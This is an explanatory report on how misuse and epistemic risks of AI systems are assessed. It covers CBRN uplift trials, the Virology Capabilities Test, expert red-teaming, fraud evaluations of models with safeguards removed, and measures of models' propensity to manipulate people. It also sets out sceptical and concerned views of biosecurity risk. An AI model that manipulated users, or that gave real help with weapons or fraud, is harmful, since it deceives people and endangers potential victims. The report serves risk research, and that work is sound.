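# How the misuse and epistemic risks of current AI systems are assessed

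## What an assessment of misuse or epistemic risk measures

General-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write software and hold conversations on almost any subject, including some where their help can do harm. Misuse risk is the risk that someone deliberately uses such a system to harm others, for instance by making a biological weapon, breaking into a computer network or committing fraud. Epistemic risk is the risk that AI damages what people believe or how they form their beliefs, through persuasion, deception, fabrication or error. Some of this damage can happen without any user intending harm. AI companies, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and academic groups try to measure these risks, often before a new model's release and sometimes afterwards.

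The results inform decisions about how to release models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, records that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The developers added these safeguards although their tests had not shown that a novice could build such a weapon with a model's help.

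### Three questions about a model

People who argue about AI misuse often mean different things by it. Some mean what a model can produce, others what a person can get done with it, and others what people are actually doing with it. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the evidence into three stages: whether an AI system can carry out a particular malicious use at all (plausibility), how well it does so (performance), and whether anyone uses it for that purpose in practice (observed use).

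One success, or something close to one, is enough to show that a misuse is plausible. In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got a chatbot to name four potential pandemic pathogens and to give instructions for making them. Policymakers and journalists took notice, but the exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the chatbot did better than a search engine. Goldstein and Sastry think it would be premature to draw any conclusion about biosecurity from it.

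At the performance stage, assessors examine quality, reliability, cost, ease of use and advantage over other tools. Some of the evidence concerns the model by itself, such as its score on a biology exam, and some concerns people who use it. Goldstein and Sastry cite an experiment in which Kreps and Kriner sent 7,132 US state legislators letters, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators' offices answered the AI-written letters only a few per cent less often than the human-written ones, which suggests that someone could use a model to fake constituents' opinions.

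Observed use covers who misuses a system, for what, and how often. This evidence can overturn expectations. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Observed use is also the evidence most prone to selection bias, because people who misuse AI try to conceal it, and the cases that investigators catch may differ from those they miss. An absence of misuse today is also weak evidence that the next model won't be misused, or that people who have yet to try won't start.

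All three stages concern how likely a misuse is. In its summary of the framework, CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where Goldstein works, leaves the severity of the harm to separate research. Severity still affects how results should be interpreted, since the same test score is more serious when the possible harm is a pandemic than when it is a scam.

### One assessment from start to finish

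*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, tested whether an unreleased model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

The assessment began with a threat model, which is a stated account of who would cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. In this one, an attacker with little scientific training and a fixed budget aims to cause mass casualties or, in the nuclear case, to acquire and move material. The baseline was what the same person could do with ordinary internet search and without the AI system. The task was to write a plan covering each step of the attack, and nobody carried out any part of it.

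The team invited over 7,000 people and ended with 527 participants, most of whom had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. One group planned with the model from the start, and another planned without it. A third planned without the model and later revised the plan with its help, so the team could measure help with an existing plan separately from help with a new one.

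A panel of 67 experts then rated the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, without knowing which ones involved AI. The team had set its capability threshold (the level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards) before it collected the data. To count as "material", an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least 10% of the scale's range, and appear in both new and revised plans.

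Only the radiological plans exceeded that threshold. Amazon added training data to address the problem and updated its content filters, and the result of a repeat test was then below the threshold.

The same study also shows why the model and the person need separate measurements. The experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 19% of biological cases and 69% of chemical ones. The study's threshold for that criterion was 10%, and the model passed it in all four fields. But in three of the four, people with the model did not write materially better plans than people with a search engine. An assessment of the model's output alone would therefore have flagged four fields instead of one.

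There are two reasons to be cautious about the three negative results. The experts were guessing how well a written plan would work, and the finding of "no material uplift" depends on the rule used as well as on the model. The rule was strict and did not count improvements that appeared only in revised plans. The chemical plans did show one such improvement, in operational matters such as evading detection.

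### The instruments

Amazon used an experiment with human participants, which is slow and expensive. Most published assessments use cheaper methods, each of which leaves something out.

Knowledge benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers, such as a graduate biology exam. They are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them on the next model. However, they don't involve a user, and some of the answers may have been in a model's training data. Developers often compare a model's score with that of human experts. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on such human baselines, consider these comparisons too loosely done and reported in too little detail to mean much.

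In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and try to get dangerous help from a model. They find problems that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. But they usually stop once the model produces harmful text, without testing whether a user could act on it. They also rarely check what the same user could have found elsewhere.

Some harms may not require a skilled user. An AI agent is a model with tools that carries out a series of steps by itself. Testers can give it a practice network to break into or real software to search for flaws. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions a competition in which one agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Such a result is weak evidence of what a beginner would accomplish with the same model, and a practice network may have no defenders watching it.

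In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. It is the only one of these instruments that directly estimates how much the AI adds to a person's ability. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes problems raised in interviews with 16 people who have run such trials. Students and professionals stand in for real attackers, who do not volunteer. A trial can test only one or a few routes to the harm, and a null result on one route does not rule out the others. Participants know whether they have the AI, and their expectations may affect how they perform. The developer may also update the model during the trial.

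Monitoring of real use draws on company logs, investigative journalism and incident databases. It needs no assumptions about what attackers would want, but it misses whatever nobody detects. Companies also cannot monitor models that people download and run on their own machines.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

The word "uplift" has no settled meaning, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces four usages. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, apply it to any gain in human performance from AI, whether its purpose is good or bad. The UK institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it for CBRN risk without a methodological definition. OpenAI has rarely used the word, and then to mean the improvement of one model version over another. For misuse, the useful sense is how much having an AI system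 improves a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with a stated baseline.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds a method around this idea, which it calls harmful capability uplift. It calls for every study to have at least three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Without the AI-only condition, a researcher cannot tell whether the person and the model achieved something together or the person passed on what the model would have produced anyway. In the second case the user's skill hardly matters, so a threat model built around skilled users covers the wrong people.

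Suppose a share *p*₀ of people succeed at the baseline and a share *p*₁ succeed with the AI. Uplift can then be a difference or a ratio:

*D* = *p*₁ − *p*₀

*U* = *p*₁ / *p*₀

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to compare success rates by their ratio rather than their difference. Suppose 2% of novices succeed at a hard task with the internet alone, and 4% succeed when they also have a model. On an easier task, adding the model raises success from 40% to 42%. The difference is two percentage points on both tasks, but the ratio is 2 on the hard task and 1.05 on the easy one. If success on the easy task rose to 50% instead, the two measures would rank the tasks in opposite order, because the easy task would have the larger difference (ten points against two) but the smaller ratio (1.25 against 2).

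Both measures are valid. The difference in success rates shows how many extra successes the AI produces. If a thousand people attempt each task, that number is twenty in both of the original cases, and somebody counting victims should care about those twenty. The ratio measures how much an existing danger has grown, and here one danger has doubled while the other has barely grown. Test tasks are usually easier than real ones, so nobody expects the success rates themselves to carry over to the real world, but one can hope, though not assume, that the ratio carries over better.

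The ratio works poorly, however, when the comparison group's success rate, *p*₀, is high or zero. It cannot exceed 1/*p*₀, so a fivefold improvement is impossible on any task where more than 20% of people succeed unaided. Yet Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety team. When nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the AI has enabled someone to do a task they could not do before. That makes sense if the true baseline is zero, but a small trial can record no successes even when the true baseline is higher. Two of the Anthropic studies they review had eight and ten people per group, and if the true success rate is 10%, a group of ten will contain no successes about a third of the time.

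Another problem is that most published ratios compare scores rather than successes. The review lists a ratio of 2.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, and 0.94 for an earlier RAND exercise in attack planning. Vaccaro and colleagues like the ratio because it has no units and can therefore be compared across studies. But scoring 2.5 times as high does not mean a plan is 2.5 times as likely to work, and a different marking scheme would have given a different ratio for the same plans.

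The number of participants a trial needs depends on the success rates being compared. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for a 95% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial meeting that standard would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to detect a rise from 2% to 4%, and nearly 16,000 in each to detect a rise from 40% to 42%. Even a fivefold rise, from 2% to 10%, requires about 220 per group. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants in total. Trials that use graded scores need fewer people than those scored pass or fail, which is one reason researchers use graded scores.

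Methodologists disagree about what should count as a positive result. Vaccaro and colleagues consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm, so they want lenient corrections when a study tests many outcomes at once. *Principles and Guidelines* asks for a stricter significance level of 0.005 on novel claims, since false positives set bad precedents in a young field. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for these studies and recommends describing how AI changes what people do. The dispute is partly about whether a trial should serve as a warning system or a scientific record, since these tolerate different mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues and *Principles and Guidelines* both ask for an estimate with its confidence interval, which at least lets readers apply whichever standard suits the decision.

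### Compared with what?

Every measure of uplift depends on a comparison, and changing the comparison can turn an alarming result into no uplift at all. Suppose that 4% of novices succeed at the same hypothetical hard task when they have a new model and the internet. The uplift depends on how often the comparison group succeeds.

| What the comparison group has | Its success rate | Difference | Ratio |
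|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1% | 3 points | 4 |
| Internet search | 2% | 2 points | 2 |
| Internet and last year's model | 3% | 1 point | 1.3 |
| Internet and a competitor's current model | 4% | 0 points | 1 |

All four rows are true of the same model at the same time. A company could therefore announce that its model adds nothing, and a critic could say that it quadruples the danger, without either misreporting a figure.

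Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to what already exists, and the disagreement is mostly about what to include in that baseline. The right baseline depends on who is using the assessment. A company deciding whether to withhold a model has reason to compare it with what competitors offer, because withholding it achieves little if attackers can use another. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on detecting outbreaks should compare a world that has all these models with a world that has none, because it needs to know how much risk they add together, even if no single release made much difference.

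Comparing each model with the previous one can hide a gradual increase in risk, which an expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called a "boiling frog" problem. If each release adds one percentage point to the success rate, every release looks harmless compared with the last, but ten releases raise the rate from 2% to 12%. Paskov and colleagues therefore distinguish the control condition, which is the comparison group within one study, from the baseline, which is the reference point for comparing studies with each other and over time.

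Even "internet only" is less clear than it was. AI tools are now built into much everyday software, and participants who are supposed to do without a chatbot can open one in another window, which would make the measured uplift too small. *Principles and Guidelines* offers a template that exposes most of these problems. A sound claim specifies the population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its uncertainty, the comparison and the period of study, most of which are missing from a claim like "the model doubles a novice's chances."

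### Why epistemic risk is harder to score

People can agree on whether a laboratory task or a network intrusion succeeded, because the cells grow or die and the intruder gets in or stays out. There is no comparable test for whether a change in someone's beliefs is harmful. If a conversation with an AI moves a person's opinion on a tax from 40 to 55 on a 100-point scale, we can't tell from the shift alone whether anything bad has happened, since the person may have learned something. Teachers, doctors and political campaigners change people's minds as part of their jobs, and a free society wants them to.

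Researchers have to distinguish manipulation from persuasion in general. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind do this by looking at how the influence works. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the listener can examine and reject, while manipulation bypasses the listener's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this view, manipulation wrongs a person even when it fails, which they call process harm. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and the new belief or action damages the person's interests.

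The assessment measures the process and the outcome of manipulation separately. The process measure, propensity, is how often the model uses manipulative techniques. To measure the outcome, or efficacy, researchers record people's beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with the model, then compare the change with that in a control group. The control group reads cards slanted towards one side, so efficacy is the conversation's influence beyond that of one-sided reading.

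Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so an automated count of manipulative phrases cannot replace an experiment on people. The outcome measure's designers call it *persuasive* efficacy because a change of belief may come from good arguments, tricks or both, and the scale does not distinguish between them.

Other evaluators do not try to separate legitimate persuasion from manipulation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a significant shift of opinion, in a person or another AI model, as successful persuasion and manipulation. By that rule, GPT-5.2 succeeded 83% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 99%. A model that used sound evidence to correct people's false beliefs would be rated as badly as one that lied to them, so these percentages measure influence and provide very little information about harm.

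Ethics also limits what an assessment can measure. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, but researchers cannot ethically cause such harm in an experiment. Akbulut and colleagues instead measure behavior with small stakes, such as whether participants will commit a little money, and treat the result as an indicator of larger risks.

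Some epistemic risks do not involve an attempt to influence anyone. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that fluent, finished answers lead people to skip checking. This is harmful even when the answers are correct, so an accuracy test would not detect it. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) adds the risks that people will depend on AI in fields they no longer understand, and that thought will narrow if most people consult models with similar training. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a gradual erosion of shared knowledge that no single deployment causes. These hypotheses are serious, but so far they are supported mostly by argument rather than measurement. A randomised trial needs a group that the AI has not reached, and researchers may be unable to find one when a change spreads through a whole society's newspapers,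 schools and search results.

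## The view that current systems add little to what is already available

People who study misuse disagree about how much current AI systems add to it. Sceptics say the marginal risk is very small. They think that if chatbots disappeared, nearly all of the danger would remain, and so would nearly all of the obstacles that keep people from doing serious harm. They can accept that chatbots sometimes give dangerous answers. But they argue that the information is already public, that the hard parts of an attack are materials, skill, distribution and intent, and that earlier warnings about AI misuse did not come true.

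### What is already public

In April 2026, several biosecurity experts told the New York Times that chatbots had given them detailed advice on turning pathogens into weapons. According to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, but they acknowledged continuing risks and said they were strengthening their safeguards.

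The companies stand to benefit from that reply, but independent researchers have reached similar conclusions. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in the RAND report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, also got some alarming answers from language models, but judged that these "generally mirror information readily available on the internet".

Public information can still be hard to find and use. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, makes this objection in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. He sees a stark difference between typing a question to get a synthesised answer and hunting for the pieces yourself, probably without success. A sceptic would reply that saving someone this effort matters only if the effort was stopping them.

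### What stops people from carrying out an attack

Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that getting a working virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells and waiting. Someone has to work out why a delicate experiment failed and fix it, which takes tacit knowledge. In a 2025 laboratory trial, AI gave novices no significant advantage. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of cold-war bioweapons programmes, says in *Bio hazards* that users who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

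Getting the materials is another obstacle, though perhaps a shrinking one. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* treats the AI risk as serious but acknowledges that AI tools won't let anyone manufacture a virus without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain. But about a decade ago, scientists rebuilt the extinct horsepox virus from made-to-order DNA that cost about $100,000, and DNA synthesis has become cheaper since.

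The standard example of how distribution can limit an attack is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. It made sarin, a nerve agent, but released the liquid so crudely that the attack killed 14 people rather than the hundreds it might have. The example offers limited reassurance because language models are fairly good at planning and logistics. Götting notes that evaluators understand this part of an attack less well than the laboratory work.

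A bioweapon attack also requires intent. The United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest bioweapon attack in its modern history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. "Having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon," Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer.

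However, the rarity of attacks is weaker evidence than it seems. Thomas Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, points out that nobody knows how many plots failed, how many the authorities prevented and how many the plotters abandoned as too difficult. If most would-be attackers gave up because the work was too hard, their lack of skill was the barrier, and a technology that supplied that skill would matter a great deal.

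### A chain of five steps

The argument about hard steps can be put in simple mathematical terms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker must get through five steps, each with some chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded.

| Step | Chance of success | Chance of the whole attack if AI made this step certain | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a workable method | 80% | 7.5 in 10,000 | 1.25 times |
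| Obtain the materials | 30% | 20 in 10,000 | 3.3 times |
| Make the agent | 5% | 120 in 10,000 | 20 times |
| Prepare it for use | 20% | 30 in 10,000 | 5 times |
| Release it before anyone intervenes | 25% | 24 in 10,000 | 4 times |

Without AI, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the five:

0.80 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.0006

The overall chance of success is then 6 in 10,000. A perfect source of information would raise it only to 7.5 in 10,000. An assistant that raised the chance of making the agent from 5% to 15% would triple the overall chance to 18 in 10,000, even though its user would still fail at that step 85% of the time.

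Raising the chance of success at any of the five steps by a tenth of its value raises the product by a tenth, whether the step is easy or hard. But hard steps leave more room for improvement, since a chance of 5% can grow twentyfold while a chance of 80% can grow by a quarter at most. A model could therefore score very well on questions about the easiest step and barely change the danger.

The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If a novice using a search engine would find a workable method only 10% of the time, which is closer to Götting's account, perfect information would make a successful attack ten times as likely. The result also depends on whether AI helps with one step or all of them. Suppose it makes the information step certain and raises each of the other four chances by half. The chance of making the agent is then only 7.5%, which would look unremarkable in a trial, but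 the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises to about 38 in 10,000, more than six times the original. The calculation also assumes that the attacker gets only one try at each step. Someone with enough time and materials for ten independent tries at a 5% step would succeed about 40% of the time, with or without AI.

### Two planning studies from 2024

Two studies of attack planning published in early 2024 provided the first experimental support for the sceptical view, though both are now mainly of historical interest.

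Mouton and colleagues organised 15 teams of researchers who played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, in four scenarios. Four teams had only the internet, while the other eleven also had one of two language models. Twelve teams had three members, ideally with a mix of strategic, biological and language-model experience, and the other three teams lacked some of that background. Every team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

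Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, rated the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility (*B*) and operational feasibility (*O*). The researchers combined the two ratings into a viability score with a geometric mean:

*V* = √(*B* × *O*)

The marking scheme has the bottleneck idea built into it, so a plan with flawless biology (9) and hopeless operations (1) scores 3, where an ordinary average would give it 5.

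Plans written with a language model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans written without one, according to the training company AI CERTs. The reported p-value was 0.64, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 64% of the time if the models made no difference. Teams using one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams using the other scored 0.56 points lower. DailyAI reported that no team produced a workable plan. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models of summer 2023.

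However, the exercise had only four comparison teams. By the usual approximation, a difference of 0.22 with that p-value is compatible with anything from a loss of just over a point to a gain of about 0.7. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a model. AI CERTs also reports that the highest score went to a team that knew language models well but had no background in biology or operations. One team's result proves nothing, but this one is awkward for anyone who cites the exercise as reassurance.

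OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study by Patwardhan and others. The participants were 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts' version did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which ones involved GPT-4.

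With GPT-4, the experts' average accuracy rose by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, although part of that gain may be only because language models write at length, while people with a search engine don't write down everything they find. Neither group became faster, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Mouton and colleagues took their results to suggest that language models did not substantially increase the risk, while OpenAI's researchers took similar statistical results to suggest that GPT-4 might improve experts' access to dangerous information. A result that is not statistically significant is compatible with no effect, but in a small study it may be equally compatible with a worrying one. A study comparing two groups of 25 people has the customary 80% chance of detecting an effect only if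 it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this limit and warned against relying on significance alone. They also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, their threshold for increased concern. More people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, though these differences were not significant either. Nobody had established how large an increase would be dangerous.

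Later models and trials have superseded both studies. In OpenAI's test, GPT-4 did not have web browsing. In later trials, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to plan the acquisition of a bioweapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Plans made with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as those made without it. A sceptic can still object that the trials did not test whether participants could carry out their plans, but can no longer claim that models make no measurable difference to planning.

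### Fraud

Fraud should be a harder case for sceptics, since a romance scam needs no laboratory and consists largely of text. In 2026 Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, which covered romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft. They imagined three kinds of criminal (a non-technical individual, a technically skilled one and an organised group) and used multi-step conversations instead of single questions.

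UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* reports more than 20,000 evaluations of 14 models. Mai and colleagues scored the responses on actionability (whether a criminal could use the material directly) and information access (whether the model gathered relevant information better than a basic web search). They gave low marks for actionability to 88.5% of the responses, and low marks for information access to 67.5%. They concluded that current models give minimal practical help with complex crime.

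This supports the sceptical view, but many of the low-scoring responses were refusals, which are weak evidence of whether the model's help would have been useful. Only 5 to 7% of responses looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of these came from open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) whose safeguards had been weakened or removed. These modified models helped substantially more than the others. Larger and newer models were not similarly more helpful, and UK AISI concluded that safety training, not capability, was the main influence on misuse risk.

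An average over 14 models understates the help a determined fraudster can get, because a fraudster would choose the most helpful model. The study also covered only text, and cloned voices and faked video may give criminals more help than text does. It included no human participants, so it was not an uplift trial.

### Hacking tests and the attacks that did not follow

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), who both worked at Cisco, make the most developed version of the argument that past warnings about AI misuse have not come true, in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They observe that researchers had warned for years about machine-written phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, although one would naively expect a surge after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An industry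 group that tracks phishing saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web domains.

If losing free domains hurt phishers more than AI that writes fluent emails helped them, then writing the emails was probably never what limited them. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite researcher Cormac Herley's suggestion that scammers make their messages implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, studies of how convincing AI-written emails are may have measured the wrong thing.

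Lukošiūtė and Swanda see a precedent in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that an image classifier misreads them. A 2013 paper that helped start the field has more than 18,000 citations, but they note that there are no documented cases of criminals using the sophisticated versions of the technique to harm a working system. Sceptics make a similar point about predictions that AI fakes would swing the 2024 elections.

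Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that a capability score covers only part of a risk assessment, and they don't conclude that language models are safe. They say an assessment should also estimate how often attackers would use the capability and how much damage they would do. Attackers adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them reach many more victims, needs little expertise or helps them evade defences. The damage depends on who adopts the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it enables attacks by people who could not carry them out before.

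Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested chat assistants on 100 technical questions of the kind an intruder might ask during an attack. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered at least 90% of them. GPT-4 and Claude were right a little over half the time, and Gemini a third of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate because the assistants sped up familiar work for people who already had some skill but did not enable complete novices to carry out an attack from start to finish.

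Critics reply that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities criminals will adopt, so evaluators should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework probably omits important factors, but they think researchers with limited time still have to set priorities. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) examines the same gap between test scores and actual danger in biology.

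The evidence has dated more than the argument about method. The phishing figures stop in 2024, and UK AISI now describes AI-enabled fraud and cybercrime as rising. The case study covers three models from 2023 and 2024, used through a chat window by a human attacker who did the work. The "moderate" rating depends on the attacker needing skill, and an AI agent could remove that need.

### Drew Endy's estimate

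Some experts still hold this view, at least about biology. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked several users who may have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons. According to the Greek news site Enikos, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, then told the New York Times that chatbots such as Claude had not yet fundamentally changed the level of danger and that their net effect on today's biosecurity risk was fairly limited. *Nové viry i toxiny už vznikají s pomocí AI*, an article in the Czech magazine Euro.cz, reported that some experts considered the cases Anthropic described to be basic research and cautioned against exaggerating their practical consequences.

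Endy's estimate is a judgement, and other experts weigh the same facts differently. Inglesby told the newspaper that a chatbot can offer a malicious user much more than a web search does, because the user can keep asking questions and get help when something goes wrong. If he is right, AI can help with the harder steps as well as the easy one of finding information. Endy welcomed Anthropic's monitoring of requests for signs of dangerous intent, so his estimate is not an argument for dropping safeguards.

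### What would change sceptics' minds

Endy's estimate applies to today's chatbots, and Enikos adds that this may change as AI models built for biology improve. One of them, Evo 2, was trained on DNA sequences instead of text. After further training on viruses that infect only bacteria, it generated hundreds of thousands of new viral genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses. Such tools are hard for a layperson to use, which limits the danger for now. But Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects AI agents to operate them on people's behalf within a few years. Chatbots would then do more than explain what scientists have already published.

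Mouton told reporters in 2024 that later models could still close the knowledge gap, though the models of the day had failed to. His team had not measured how far short the earlier models fell.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda are the most specific about what would worry them more. One such development would be an open-weight model without safety training that answered their questions much more accurately, since novices might then gain more than expected. Another would be the release of free tools that automated what a ransomware gang does after breaking into a network, because these would save the gang labour and let it attack many more victims. Lower costs might also make previously unprofitable attacks worthwhile. They cite an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that AI does some software tasks for about a thirtieth of the cost of human labour. In fraud, open-weight models without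 safeguards already give substantially more help than other models, so the risk now depends heavily on how capable those models become.

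## The view that current systems already put dangerous skills within more people's reach

Some biosecurity researchers think the help current language models give already puts some dangerous skills within more people's reach. They agree with sceptics that nearly all the relevant biology is public and that an attacker faces several hard steps, but they doubt that public information is much use to a beginner whose experiment has failed. The beginner must guess which of a dozen things went wrong, find the few places where anyone has discussed that fault, and decide whether the advice suits the materials on the bench. A language model can select and combine information from the pages a search engine would return, and keep answering as the user reports what happened next.

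Jasper Götting's contrast between getting a synthesised answer and hunting for the pieces summarises the argument. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* develops it by describing how virologists whose experiments fail show pictures of their cells and pages of their notebooks to colleagues who have spent years on the same technique. SecureBio thinks models have assembled "the equivalent of conversations with hundreds of specialists" from fragments in papers, patents and online forums. Each fragment may be public, but until recently only someone with the right colleagues could get the assembled advice. Harvard's Belfer Center considers this lowering of barriers the most immediate misuse risk from AI in biology.

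### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test to find out whether models can give this kind of advice. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience (the average was nearly six years), and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experimental situation and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions, without either side knowing the other's identity. SecureBio then removed every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, leaving 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

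The web-search filter makes the test relevant to the dispute about public information. If models only repeated what a search engine finds, they should do badly on questions chosen because searching had failed to answer them.

For a human comparison, SecureBio gave each virologist questions on the methods they said they knew best. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the leading model when SecureBio published its results in 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test. Each virologist had answered only part of the test, so it is fairer to compare scores on the same questions, and on that measure o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists. The first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. By spring 2026 the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times.

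Scores from different reports may not be comparable. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, uses only the 107 questions that need no image from a benchmark of 279. Experts scored 21.1% on those 107.

The specialists scored low even though the questions were in their own fields. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed was the right solution. SecureBio concludes that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying their field's consensus, while models are good at it because their training text contains so much of it. Some of the answers may instead reflect the habits of particular laboratories, and SecureBio did find a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key. Either way, a high score means that a model agrees with the question-writers, and nobody has checked how often its advice would rescue a real experiment.

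The test has other limits. It covers methods that scientists use every day for beneficial research, and SecureBio left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous. *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore treats the score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The test also doesn't show what novices could get from the model, and in a separate study novices with AI help scored only 28%.

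SecureBio grants that it is partly true that a person who can ask such detailed questions already knows a lot of virology. But it argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a learner to the point where only an experienced colleague could help, and that the test covers the problems that arise there. SecureBio also asked some of the virologists who had taken part whether a model that matched their own performance on such problems would make them more productive in the laboratory. Almost all of them expected large gains, but they all said they did not yet use language models in their work.

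### Is tacit knowledge a fixed barrier?

Sceptics often treat tacit knowledge as the part of laboratory work that a chatbot cannot supply. Donoughe wrote the essay *When AI outgrows our best scientists* as he stepped down as director of SecureBio's AI group. In it, he argues that experiments should determine how much expertise really is tacit. He says SecureBio's work so far has found that scientists overestimate their own abilities, how far they agree with one another on supposedly settled topics, and how hard it is to put their knowledge into words. He infers that tacit knowledge matters less than many people think, though he considers the question open.

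The essay gives no figures for these findings, so they are weaker evidence than the test scores. They do suggest that the phrase "tacit knowledge" covers two kinds of knowledge. One kind is unwritten only because nobody has bothered to write it down, or because it is scattered across many conversations, and a model can acquire it. The other kind, such as a steady hand or the ability to see when a culture looks wrong, is harder to convey in text, although a user can send a model a photograph of the culture.

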